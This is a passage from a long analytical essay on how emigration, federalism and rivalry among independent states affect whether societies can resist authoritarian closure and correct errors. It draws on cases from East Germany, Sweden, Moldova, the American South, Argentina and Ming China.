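In a 2003 article, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German counties. They found that protest tended to increase with emigration up to a point and then decline. Departures at first encouraged protest because they signalled discontent and gave people a shared grievance, but further emigration took away the friends and colleagues through whom people organised. Pfaff developed this into a general theory of how exit affects collective action in *Exit-Voice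 Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). His theory reconciles Hirschman's two accounts, but a government or a protester could not easily tell in advance where the turning point lies.

East Germany was also an unusual case, because few closed governments have as much to fear from an open border. Its emigrants could move to a richer democracy that shared their language and treated them as citizens on arrival. Communist leaders in Poland and Hungary could allow political reform and still hope to keep some influence. East Germany's leaders had no such prospect, because without communism their country had little reason to remain separate from West Germany.

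The episode still supports the case for plurality in one respect. East Germans had wanted to leave for decades, but they could do so in large numbers only after another government, Hungary's, changed its policy. Hungary could not have made that decision if a single authority had controlled every border in central Europe.

### Emigrants from Sweden and Moldova

Economists have tested the two mechanisms by comparing localities. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019), Karadja and Prawitz studied nineteenth-century Swedish emigration to the United States. Because discontent might cause both emigration and political activity, simply comparing districts with many and few emigrants would mislead. They therefore looked for emigration that had begun for reasons unrelated to politics.

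Severe frosts struck parts of Sweden between 1864 and 1867. People in the affected areas who lived near an emigration port could leave more cheaply than people further away, and the first emigrants made it easier for others to follow over the next decades. Karadja and Prawitz used this combination of frost and travel cost to estimate the effect of emigration itself. They found that it substantially increased local demand for political change, as shown by membership of the labour movement, strikes and voting. The data cover 1.1 million emigrants, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of mass emigration on political institutions?*

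Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests why. Workers with contacts in America could find jobs there, so they had more bargaining power with their Swedish employers and could more easily risk joining a union. The game predicts this for people whose prospects abroad improve, but not so much that they all leave.

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the result. In a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), he argues that the method fails to isolate emigration to America because it leaves out movement within Sweden, controls too little for other differences between districts, and measures emigration with systematic errors. If frost and distance from a port also affected politics in some other way, the method would wrongly attribute that effect to emigration. In the published version, whose abstract appears in Stockholm University's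 *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), he reports that the findings do not hold with better control variables, valid statistical inference or a more appropriate measure of emigration. These serious objections leave the bargaining explanation plausible but without firm support from Sweden.

Moldova offers a test of whether emigrants pass political ideas on to people at home. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, many Moldovans went abroad to work, some to Russia and others to western Europe. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues (2017) used data on communities and individuals to study how this emigration affected elections over the following decade. They conclude that it strongly influenced votes and political preferences, and helped bring down the last Communist government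 in Europe, which lost power in 2009.

The effects of emigration differed with the destination, which suggests that emigrants passed on information and attitudes from the democracies where they lived. If emigration had mattered only because it removed some voters or brought money into their villages, working in Moscow should have had much the same effect as working in Milan. However, migrants were not randomly assigned to destinations, and communities with ties to the West may already have been changing.

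In both cases, people at home could also act on what they learned. Most Swedish workers could not vote until the early twentieth century because of property and income rules, but they could form unions. Moldovans could vote their government out. Neither case shows that emigrants' letters would have the same effect in a country without unions or contested elections.

### Emigration as a safety valve

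Some rulers have encouraged exit because it rids them of opponents. Hirschman noted in 1970 that Latin American governments had long been content to see their critics go into exile, and that the region's generous tradition of asylum could almost count as a conspiracy to restrain voice. He cited a Colombian law that paid former presidents living abroad as many US dollars as they would have received in pesos at home, when a dollar was worth five to ten pesos.

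Cuba used the same method on a larger scale. In August 1994, after a riot on Havana's seafront, Fidel Castro announced that the authorities would no longer stop people from leaving by sea. More than 30,000 left on rafts and small boats within weeks. Cuba had no protests of comparable size until 2021. Policing and economic recovery may explain much of that calm, but the timing of the announcement suggests that Castro saw emigration as a way to reduce unrest.

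Whether the remedy works seems to depend on where people go. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), the political scientists Michael Miller and Margaret Peters used half a century of data on migration between countries. They predicted each country's emigration from its geography and its social and economic conditions, because governments influence who leaves. Autocracies whose emigrants were predicted to go mainly to democracies were more likely to democratise. Autocracies with more predicted economic emigration were more likely to survive, perhaps because it brought in money and removed discontented people. Autocrats also appeared to understand the difference, since they restricted emigration more when its likely destinations were democratic.

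This fits the Moldovan evidence, and it means that open societies matter as destinations for emigrants. An autocracy surrounded by other autocracies can let its people work abroad at little risk to itself. In a world with fewer democracies, more emigrants would therefore go to other autocracies, which helps keep the rulers they left behind in power. But emigration can be hard to stop once a government has allowed it. In East Germany, letting selected people leave also made others want to go, because the emigrants gave those at home contacts in the West.

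### Borders, costs and refusals

Exit is least available where people need it most. China's starving peasants had little chance to leave during the Great Leap Forward, and East Germany's guards shot people who tried to cross the Wall. A government can also let people leave but charge more than most can pay. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for their schooling, and the fee could equal several years' salary. Other governments have issued few passports, confiscated emigrants' property or punished the relatives they left behind.

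Someone who leaves a country must still find another that will let her in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises a right to leave any country and a right to seek and enjoy asylum, but no general right to enter another country. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost all of them declined to take many more. The German government was then still pressing Jews to emigrate, but many who had permission to leave were trapped because they had nowhere to go. Dozens of open societies provide little refuge if they all refuse entry at once, as they may well do when one crisis sends people to every border or the same fear of immigration spreads among their voters.

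### Governments that pursue their exiles

Governments may still target those who do find refuge abroad. *Transnational repression* is a government's use of violence, detention, deportation or threats to silence its critics abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026), a report for the American organisation Freedom House, records 126 direct physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have been responsible, more than a quarter of the world's governments. Afghanistan, Benin, Georgia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe joined the list in 2025.

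Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports that thirty governments acted against exiles that year, with China, Vietnam and Russia doing so most often. The count relies on public reporting and probably captures only a small fraction of cases. It also leaves out online threats, which cost a government much less than an assassination.

Most of these incidents needed help from the country where the exile was living. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up more than three quarters of the 126 incidents. Southeast Asia and East Africa together accounted for 69 of the total. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to resettle them. A Thai minister said this avoided retaliation from China. Kenya admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition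 politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and officials cited the national interest and trade between the two countries.

Closed societies tend to have closed neighbours, which is a form of correlated closure. People who flee on foot or with little money usually reach a neighbouring country first. If these neighbours return each other's dissidents, the number of open societies elsewhere makes little difference to people who cannot reach them.

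Some governments also exploit Interpol, which circulates arrest requests among its 196 member countries. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 incidents in 2025 to such requests. Interpol has 45 staff to review more than 10,000 of its main notices a year, and it generally presumes that a member's request is reasonable. Leaked documents showed that it approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it added extra checks because of the invasion of Ukraine. A shared system that lets any member government seek arrests in all the others makes a world of many separate societies less useful as a refuge.

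Democracies offer more protection, but not reliably. In October 2025 French police moved a Russian human rights campaigner between safe houses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find that democratic governments rarely if ever help foreign security services directly, but that their immigration systems can have the same effect. The United States deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russia arrested both on their return. It also sent dozens of asylum-seekers back to Iran, including Christian converts and protesters.

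The effort that governments put into attacking exiles is indirect evidence that criticism from abroad matters. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* describes exiles who continue work they could no longer do at home, publicise abuses and support people who stayed, and it interprets the attacks as attempts to stop them. Governments might also attack exiles out of revenge or to frighten people at home, so the effort does not show how much influence exiles have. But it does show that many rulers are unwilling to leave people alone after they emigrate.

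### Hume's sailor and the democratic case for exit

These obstacles limit what a government may infer from people staying. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume attacked the idea, associated with John Locke, that anyone who remains in a country has tacitly agreed to obey its government. Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages is free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

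Hume was arguing against a theory of political obligation, but his example also shows why exit is an unreliable signal of how well a country is governed. If few people leave, the government may be doing well, or the people may have nowhere to go. Hume added that some rulers forbid departure, and that a prince who saw many of his subjects leaving would restrain them to prevent the depopulation of his kingdom. Rulers can therefore stop people from leaving just when their departure would be most informative.

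Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, defends exit as a democratic power despite such problems. He argues that democratic theorists have concentrated on giving members an effective voice and have often dismissed exit as suitable only for markets. But the right and the ability to leave can protect people without demanding much of them, particularly those who have no voice. A person who can leave doesn't have to speak well, win a majority or persuade anyone. Those in charge may treat her better because they know she could go.

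This argument does not assume that those who stay have consented, so Hume's sailor, who would drown if he left his ship, is no objection to it. His predicament is a reason to make leaving safer. For Warren, what matters is whether people can leave without losing too much, and institutions affect how likely that is. They can help by recognising foreign qualifications, letting people take their pensions with them, or admitting refugees without requiring papers that a hostile government would have to issue.

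Warren's case is strongest for employers, schools and associations, which people can leave without giving up their home and language. Leaving a country is rarely easy for everyone, and making it somewhat easier may at first help only the educated and well connected. In that case, the government loses its most effective critics while most of the population still cannot leave, like the man on Hume's ship. Easier exit then strengthens those who stay only if it extends to people who otherwise could not credibly threaten to leave, and only if their government still needs them.

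## Federalism as protection against a closed centre

A federation is a country whose constitution divides power between a central government and the governments of its member states. A member's government can oppose the centre without anyone having to move. If the central government closes, the members might keep some ability to correct errors and help the centre reopen. Whether they can depends on what they control and how far the centre controls them.

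### Division, experiment and competition

James Madison argued for dividing power in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. In a single republic, he wrote, the people give all their power to one government and rely on its departments to restrain one another. Americans would first divide that power between the federal government and the states, then divide each share among departments. He called this "a double security", because the two governments would control each other while each controlled itself.

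German history suggests that opponents of democracy take this obstacle seriously. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia, a Social Democratic stronghold with about three fifths of Germany's population. Soon after taking power, the Nazis brought the states under central control. The drafters of West Germany's constitution responded by making its federal structure unamendable (Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, 2024). But the Prussian case also shows that a centre with emergency powers can remove the obstacle quickly.

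The best-known argument for letting states experiment comes from US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. In his dissent in *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* (1932), he wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". When a whole country has the same policy, it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the policy or from bad luck, but a neighbouring state without the policy offers a comparison. The case concerned an Oklahoma law that required ice companies to obtain a licence. The court's majority struck down the law, so the state could experiment only as far as a central institution allowed.

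The political scientist Barry Weingast was more interested in competition. A government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it, and Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had helped to solve this problem in England and the United States. What he called *market-preserving federalism* has five conditions:

1. At least two levels of government rule the same people, each with its own defined area of authority.
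2. Some institution makes this autonomy durable, so that the centre cannot cancel it at will.
3. The members have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
4. The country is a common market, in which members cannot put up trade barriers against each other.
5. Members face a hard budget constraint, which means that they cannot print money or count on the centre to pay their debts.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Market Preserving Federalism in the USA* explains that conditions 1 and 2 describe a stable federation. The other three conditions make its members compete. Under them, a state that seizes property or protects a favoured firm loses investment to its neighbours and has to bear the loss itself.

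Condition 2 is the hardest to meet, because a centre that could overrule the members needs a reason not to. Weingast argued that citizens must agree closely enough on the limits of government to punish any breach, including one that harms someone else. Competition can also exist without much capacity for correction. In 1995 Weingast, Gabriella Montinola and Yingyi Qian applied the theory to China, where local governments competed for investment under a party that nobody could vote out.

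The political theorist Jacob Levy doubts that real federations resemble any of these models. In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), he observes that provinces are too few, too large, too rigid and too closely tied to ethnic or cultural identity to compete for residents as Tiebout's towns do. He uses this to defend federalism. If its purpose is to counter the centralisation of power, provinces need enough people who feel loyal to them and will defend their powers. Quebec would be harder to abolish than an efficient administrative district with interchangeable residents.

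States without a distinct culture can also resist the centre. In *Federalism, jurisdiction, and resistance* (2017), Levy points out that Washington State brought the lawsuit that suspended President Trump's first ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Minnesota joined it and seventeen other states supported it, even though immigration is a federal matter. However, local loyalty can be equally effective at protecting a closed province from an open centre.

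### Why states may experiment too little

In *Risk Taking and Reelection*, Rose-Ackerman (1980) questioned whether federalism promotes innovation, because a politician whose experiment fails can lose office, while politicians elsewhere can wait and copy whatever succeeds.

Suppose that two states, A and B, could each test a new treatment programme for drug addiction. A trial costs the state that runs it 3 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. A successful programme is worth 10 to each state, and either can copy it at no cost. One trial is therefore worth 5 to each state on average, before its cost:

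| | B runs a trial | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs a trial** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 5 |
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |

Each state would run the trial if it knew the other would not, but each prefers the other to do it. If they cannot coordinate and both reason in the same way, each runs a trial with 40 per cent probability. At that probability, waiting is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as running the trial. There is a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that neither runs a trial, although a single trial would bring them a combined gain of 7. If the trial cost 6, neither would ever run it alone, even though its total expected benefit would be 10.

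More states make the problem worse. With ten, the same reasoning gives a 57 per cent chance that nobody runs a trial, and with fifty, 59 per cent, even though a successful programme would now help fifty states instead of two. Cai and Treisman (2007) likewise find in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of units.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, shows that free-riding can encourage variety when several policies are worth testing, because each government may then learn more from a unique experiment than from repeating its neighbour's. States also adopt different policies because their voters want different things, and others can learn from the results even if nobody intended an experiment.

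But variety is less useful if no one else can apply the results. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models states that choose which policy to test as well as whether to test one. They would learn most from each other by testing similar policies, but each moves towards a policy that suits its own conditions and is of little use to its neighbours, who then have to run their own trials.

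Callander and Harstad's remedy for too little experimentation is a central government that lets states experiment and then imposes a common policy. States compete to develop the policy that the centre will choose, which draws their experiments closer together. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this "clumsy central government" would guide the states without taking their power. That may be true of a centre that wants to find the best policy. But a closed centre with the same authority could impose its own policy and end the comparison between states, so their remedy may weaken the protection that Madison wanted.

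### Whether federations resist democratic decline

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak tested Madison's claim on 105 democracies, 18 of them federal. Each had scored at least 0.5 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy for eight consecutive years between 1974 and 2021. Democracy declined markedly in 22 per cent of the federal countries and 20 per cent of the *unitary* ones, in which the national government is supreme. Where democracy declined, 50 per cent of the federal countries and 53 per cent of the unitary ones became autocracies. The declines were deeper and faster in federations, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

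Only four of the 18 federations declined, which is compatible with a true rate of decline anywhere between about 6 and 48 per cent. The study could therefore easily miss a large effect. The lack of a clear difference is good evidence that federalism does not reliably prevent decline, but weak evidence that it has no effect.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism helps only under two demanding conditions. The states must control important functions such as courts, policing and elections, and enough of them must be in the hands of politicians independent of the national leader. Madison wrote before modern parties existed, and a governor from the president's party may have little wish to restrain him. The four cases fit the argument:

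| Country and leader | What the states controlled | Who governed the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Donald Trump (2017–21) | Elections, their own courts and most policing | Trump's party had full control of 22 of 50 in 2020 | Stayed a democracy |
| Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro (2019–23) | Large revenues, public services and military police, but not elections | Allies won 13 of 27 governorships, and some later broke with him | Stayed a democracy |
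| India, Narendra Modi (from 2014) | Some services, under a centre with strong powers to intervene | Modi's party and its partners governed 21 of 29 by 2018 | Electoral autocracy by 2019, though experts disagree |
| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez (1999–2013) | Little revenue of their own, and no courts or elections | The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 | Became an autocracy |

The 2020 American election shows most clearly how the protection works. After losing, Trump needed state officials or judges to overturn the results. The 22 states his party fully controlled had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 he needed, and some Republican officials refused to help. Georgia's secretary of state rejected his request to "find" 11,780 votes. Trump and his allies lost 61 of their 62 lawsuits, most of them in state courts. *Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman 2020) had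 already stressed the importance of state election officials, judges, police and prosecutors whom the federal government cannot dismiss even in an emergency.

Brazil gives weaker support, since national courts ran the election and defended its result. Kaufman and colleagues credit federalism with an indirect role, arguing that strong local political machines kept the national parties fragmented, so Bolsonaro lacked the disciplined majority he would have needed to capture those courts. The four cases also cannot show which condition matters more, because both largely held in the United States and Brazil and both failed in India and Venezuela.

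Recent assessments are less optimistic. The legal scholar James Gardner reviews theory and evidence in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* (2026) and finds that states often resist an authoritarian centre, which tends to punish and suppress them. He thinks the most likely outcome is some form of electoral autocracy, whether the country is federal or unitary. One reason, according to his chapter *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States*, is that the two levels of government are too intertwined to insulate themselves from each other. Aroney, Costa and Cunha (2026) go further and describe federalism as a possible tool of autocratic consolidation.

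A summary of Gardner's article, *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), concludes more hopefully that federalism can delay authoritarianism and preserve opposition parties until a later political opening. These views are compatible, because delay is valuable if an election, a split in the ruling party or a leader's death might change the outcome. But it is of little use to states that depend on the centre for money or whose rights depend on captured courts. Rocco and Nolette (2026), in *Making Federalism Work (for Democracy)*, also think the formal check is weak. They see state governments as having money, legal powers and organisation that officials can use to make authoritarian actions harder, if they choose to.

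### When the member states decline

Democracy can also deteriorate in the states themselves. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) measured the quality of democracy in the American states from 2000 to 2018. His State Democracy Index combines 51 indicators covering *gerrymandering* (drawing electoral districts to favour a party), the ease of voting, safeguards such as audits after elections, and outcomes such as waiting times at polling places and how closely policy follows public opinion.

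Grumbach treated a state's democratic performance as something that nobody can observe directly, like a student's ability in an exam. In his model, a state's expected result on indicator j is β_j·θ − α_j, where θ is the state's underlying score that year, β_j measures how strongly the indicator reflects that score, and α_j adjusts for how demanding the indicator is. The model estimates all three from how the indicators vary together, so Grumbach didn't have to choose the weights himself. Weighting every indicator equally gave very similar results.

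North Carolina and Wisconsin were among the most democratic states in 2000 and close to the bottom by 2018. In North Carolina, Republicans won control of the legislature in 2010, redrew the districts and later made voting harder. In 2018 they won about 50.3 per cent of the two-party vote and 10 of the state's 13 seats in Congress.

To find the cause of such changes, Grumbach compared the change in each state's score after a new party took control with the changes in other states over the same years. Full Republican control lowered the score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. Close competition between the parties, ideological polarisation and changes in a state's racial make-up explained much less. Because Republican governments acted similarly in states as different as Alabama and Wisconsin, he concluded that the national party was the main influence.

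The size of the effect depends partly on the period. Republicans made large gains in 2010, just before states redrew their districts, so they had an unusual opportunity to gerrymander. Critics may also dispute whether every indicator, such as strict voter ID rules, measures democracy. Even so, if two national parties largely determine how state governments behave, as Grumbach concludes, fifty states provide far fewer than fifty separate chances of staying open.

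Grumbach also warns that the differences he measured are small compared with those of earlier periods, when some states denied most of their Black citizens the vote.

### One-party rule in the American South

After the Civil War, the federal government extended citizenship to four million people and the vote to more than a million. Gibson (2013), in *Subnational Authoritarianism in the United States*, calls this the most extensive territorial democratisation in history. The democratisation did not last. From 1890, Southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other barriers, and the Democratic Party excluded Black voters from the primaries that in practice decided elections. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

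Robert Mickey's *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015) describes the Southern states from the 1890s to the early 1970s as pockets of authoritarian rule within a federal democracy that sustained them. Conservative Democrats built these regimes to protect their own careers, white supremacy and a supply of cheap farm labour. The political scientist William Riker wrote in 1964 that Americans who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism.

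Black Southerners could leave more easily than people in almost any other closed society. About six million moved north and west between the 1910s and 1970, without needing a visa or learning a new language. Southern landowners needed their labour, and in theory a government that needs its people should give way to those who can leave. But the Southern regimes outlasted most of the migration. A Black Southerner who protested could lose her job, her home or her life, and very few people will take that risk while they can still leave quietly.

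Gibson (2005), in *Boundary Control*, explains how local rulers survive inside a national democracy. In an unequal conflict, the stronger side gains by keeping others out and the weaker side by bringing them in. A provincial ruler therefore tries to keep disputes local, while the opposition looks for national allies. Gibson identifies three strategies that rulers use, all of which appeared in the South:

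- They monopolise power within the province. Southern Democrats did so by deciding who could vote.
- They gain influence in national politics. Southern members of Congress held safe seats, rose by seniority to lead important committees and could block legislation. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but none of them got through the Senate.
- They control the links between the province and the centre. Southern officials decided how much federal money reached Black residents, and the same party organisations chose who spoke for the region in Washington.

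National leaders often tolerate such rulers because they supply votes and legislators. Gibson notes that a country's transition to democracy can even strengthen these rulers, because it weakens the centre's control over the provinces and makes them valuable allies to national parties.

This strategy fails when a local conflict becomes a national one. In the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero, Carlos Juárez had dominated politics since 1949. After two young women were murdered in a case linked to the provincial elite, mass protests attracted the national press. In April 2004 President Néstor Kirchner removed Juárez's wife, who was then governor, and appointed a federal administrator. In the Mexican state of Oaxaca that year, national party leaders made their weak local branches unite against the governor's chosen successor, who won only narrowly amid reports of widespread fraud.

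The South reopened in a similar way but far more slowly. The Supreme Court outlawed whites-only primaries in 1944. The civil rights movement then turned local repression into a national issue, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The act suspended literacy tests, let federal officials register voters and required some states to get approval before changing their election rules. According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent before the act to about 60 per cent in 1967. Mickey emphasises that pressure also came from inside the Southern states. Federal law was therefore not the only cause of the change, but local protest had not achieved anything comparable without it.

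Migration probably helped too. A Black family that moved from Mississippi to Chicago could vote for members of Congress, which had the power to overrule Mississippi. Black voters in Northern cities gave politicians in both parties a reason to support civil rights. Migration between countries does not give people this kind of influence. An East German who fled to Hamburg could vote only for a West German government, which had no authority over East Germany.

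Relying on the centre has a disadvantage, because it can withdraw its protection from every state at once. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court effectively ended the Voting Rights Act's requirement for prior approval. The newsletter that published Stark's *Firebreak Federalism* in May 2026 reported that another ruling had just gutted the act and that several states had moved quickly to take advantage.

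### Member states and independent polities

A federation's members share a constitution, so one amendment or court ruling can change the rules for all of them. They share an army that the centre commands. They often also share parties, which can spread a national leader's influence quickly. Modi's party governed five Indian states in 2013, and by 2018 it governed 21 with its partners.

These links also allow the centre to rescue a closed province. Had Santiago del Estero been a separate country, Kirchner would have had no legal power to remove its rulers. But the centre can also use this power to crush an open province. India's constitution lets the centre suspend a state's government in exceptional circumstances, much as Argentina's does. Modi's government used this power against two states in 2016, and the Supreme Court reversed it both times. In 2019 the government went further and abolished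 the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir, India's only state with a Muslim majority. A court can allow the rescues and block the abuses only as long as it stays independent.

Joining a federation can make a society less likely to close and stay closed, but it can also make it more likely that every society closes. In the earlier example, ten societies each had a separate 20 per cent chance of closing in a century, so the chance that all ten closed was about one in ten million. Suppose instead that they form a federation whose centre has a 10 per cent chance of closing, which would close every member too. If the centre stays open, it reopens nine out of ten members that close. The chance that all ten close rises to 10 per cent, but the chance that any given member closes and stays closed falls from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1).

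With these figures, a federation makes each person safer but humanity as a whole less safe. Several federations independent of one another could offer much of both protections, provided none conquers the rest.

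## Rivalry among independent states

Fully independent states have no central authority over them that could rescue a closed state or suppress an open one. They influence each other mainly as rivals. Since the eighteenth century, many writers have argued that this rivalry made Europe freer and more inventive than a single empire would have been.

### Hume's critics and Gibbon's fugitive

David Hume argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that nothing helps learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states that trade and exchange ideas. He credited small states with "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). By authority he meant reputation, which he thought could destroy free inquiry as thoroughly as a king could. He argued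 that neighbouring peoples are jealous of each other and therefore slow to accept each other's judgement in matters of taste and reasoning.

Hume's example was the physics of Descartes. The French embraced it, but scholars in other countries found its weaknesses. Newton's harshest critics were also foreigners. Hume thought China had considerable learning, but because it had one language and one law, the authority of Confucius spread everywhere and nobody dared to resist it. On this theory of how societies detect mistakes, people with no stake in a thinker's fame are more willing to look for errors in his work, provided they can read it.

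The historian Edward Gibbon was more concerned with the critic's safety. In *The Constitution In The Age Of The Antonines*, a chapter of his history of Rome's decline (1776), he observed that the enemy of a modern tyrant could cross a border, make a new living and complain freely. The Roman Empire filled the known world, so the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for anyone the emperor disliked. The poet Ovid needed no guards in his exile on the Black Sea. One Roman of rank tried to flee to the Parthians but got no further than the straits of Sicily, and the emperor Tiberius saw so little danger in the example that he did not bother to punish him.

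Rome had a powerful independent rival in Parthia, but Romans could not easily go and live there. Gibbon accordingly attributed Europe's advantage to its common religion, language and manners as well as to its division into independent states.

Gibbon, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781), added that having many states made it less likely that all would be ruled badly at once. Europe had twelve kingdoms, three notable republics and many smaller states, so a gifted ruler might govern in the north while fools reigned in the south. He also thought European civilisation would survive even if barbarians conquered everything as far as the Atlantic, because ten thousand ships would carry the survivors to America. Gibbon thought rivalry among these states did little harm, because Europeans fought only "temperate and undecisive contests". Eleven years later France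 went to war with its neighbours, and the fighting that followed killed several million people by 1815.

### Refuge, imitation and the penalty for falling behind

Rivalry could protect the capacity for correction in several ways, and they need different conditions.

Critics suppressed by one government can continue their work if another state shelters them. In 1762 a Paris court ordered the arrest of Jean-Jacques Rousseau for his book *Émile*. Geneva burned the book, and Bern expelled him. He found shelter in Neuchâtel, which belonged to the king of Prussia. When hostile neighbours drove him out, David Hume brought him to England. Books banned in one state could also be published in another. The Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish in 1633, but a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his *Two New Sciences* five years later.

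If ten rulers each had an 80 per cent chance of banning a certain book and decided independently, all ten would ban it only about 11 per cent of the time. But Catholic rulers took guidance from the same Church, so their decisions were not independent. It therefore mattered a great deal to Galileo that Leiden, where he published *Two New Sciences*, was Protestant.

Imitation can happen without persecution or threat. In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, Hume argued that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them, and that only a nation of middlemen such as the Dutch had reason to dread its neighbours' improvement. Governments can copy political institutions in the same way. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced a secret ballot on government-printed papers in 1856. Britain adopted it in 1872 and most American states did so around 1890, though they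 were under no threat from Australia. However, people can copy a bad institution as easily as a good one, and they often notice a neighbour's wealth or power first.

Rivalry puts pressure even on rulers who have no wish to learn. A government that taxes badly or bans useful techniques may lose territory to one that does not. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 exposed how backward the country was and contributed to the abolition of serfdom in 1861, though the reform had other causes too. But fear of rivals pushes rulers only towards changes that help win wars, and these can make a state much stronger without making it any easier to criticise. Earlier, Peter the Great had copied Dutch shipbuilding and Swedish administration and defeated Sweden, but he increased the burdens on Russia's serfs to pay for his reforms and the war.

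### Many states and one market in ideas

Economic historians later used these arguments to explain why sustained economic growth began in Europe. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), treated Europe's system of states as insurance against stagnation, because if one government blocked a new technique, another might adopt it.

Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) explains why political division alone would not have been enough. A thinker in a tiny isolated state would have had few readers and few critics. But between about 1500 and 1700, European scholars wrote to each other across borders, often in Latin, and formed a community they called the Republic of Letters. They competed for reputation among readers all over the continent, while no ruler controlled more than a part of it. Mokyr therefore attributes Europe's intellectual progress to political division combined with a shared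 market in ideas. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) cites his earlier remark that many of the most innovative intellectuals took advantage of the competition between states.

Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), gives more weight to the fact that no one ever rebuilt the Roman Empire. After it fell, Europe contained several states of roughly similar strength. No ruler could shut down an innovation everywhere, and governments had to improve their institutions to fight their neighbours. Jones, Mokyr and Scheidel all accept that division had drawbacks, such as tariffs and more frequent wars, but think that better incentives for innovation outweighed them, according to the blog *(Roughly) Daily*.

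Studies of rivalry among European states are mainly about growth, which is only loosely connected with the capacity for correction. In 1750 almost no European could vote a ruler out of office, so nearly every state on the continent failed Popper's test. But rivalry plausibly preserved the ability to find errors and argue about them, first in science and later in politics.

Neighbouring states can preserve a book without such rivalry. Song Yingxing's illustrated encyclopaedia of Chinese technology, published in 1637, became so rare in China that scholars there had to reprint it in the 1920s from a Japanese edition. By then much of its practical knowledge was obsolete.

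### The end of the Ming voyages

The best-known example of the danger of unity comes from fifteenth-century China. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven large fleets for the Ming dynasty, some of which reached East Africa. Then the court stopped sending them. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), attributes this to a struggle between the court eunuchs, who ran the voyages, and their opponents. The opponents won, and because China was a single state, their victory ended the voyages for the whole country. In China, Diamond writes, "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation". Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal had refused it.

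Historians dispute several parts of this story:

- The voyages may not have been exploration. Edward Dreyer, in *Zheng He* (2007), describes them as armed missions to bring foreign rulers into China's tribute system, along routes that merchants already knew.
- Ending them may have been sensible. They were expensive, and the dynasty faced a more serious threat from the Mongols in the north.
- The decision did not end Chinese seafaring. The dynasty's founder had banned private overseas trade in 1371, before the voyages began, but merchants kept trading illegally, and the court legalised much of their business in 1567.
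- More than one ruler was involved. One emperor cancelled the voyages in 1424, his successor sent another in 1431, and no later Ming emperor revived them.

The successive decisions weaken the image of a lone despot, but they do not refute Diamond's argument. They suggest that a settled official consensus can be as hard to escape as a ruler's whim, and a disappointed admiral had no second Chinese court to turn to. But the concentration of power that let later emperors cancel the voyages had also made them possible, by letting one emperor order fleets larger than any Portugal could build. Unity makes a society's choices more extreme in both directions, so the case for division depends on mistakes being harder to reverse than missed opportunities.

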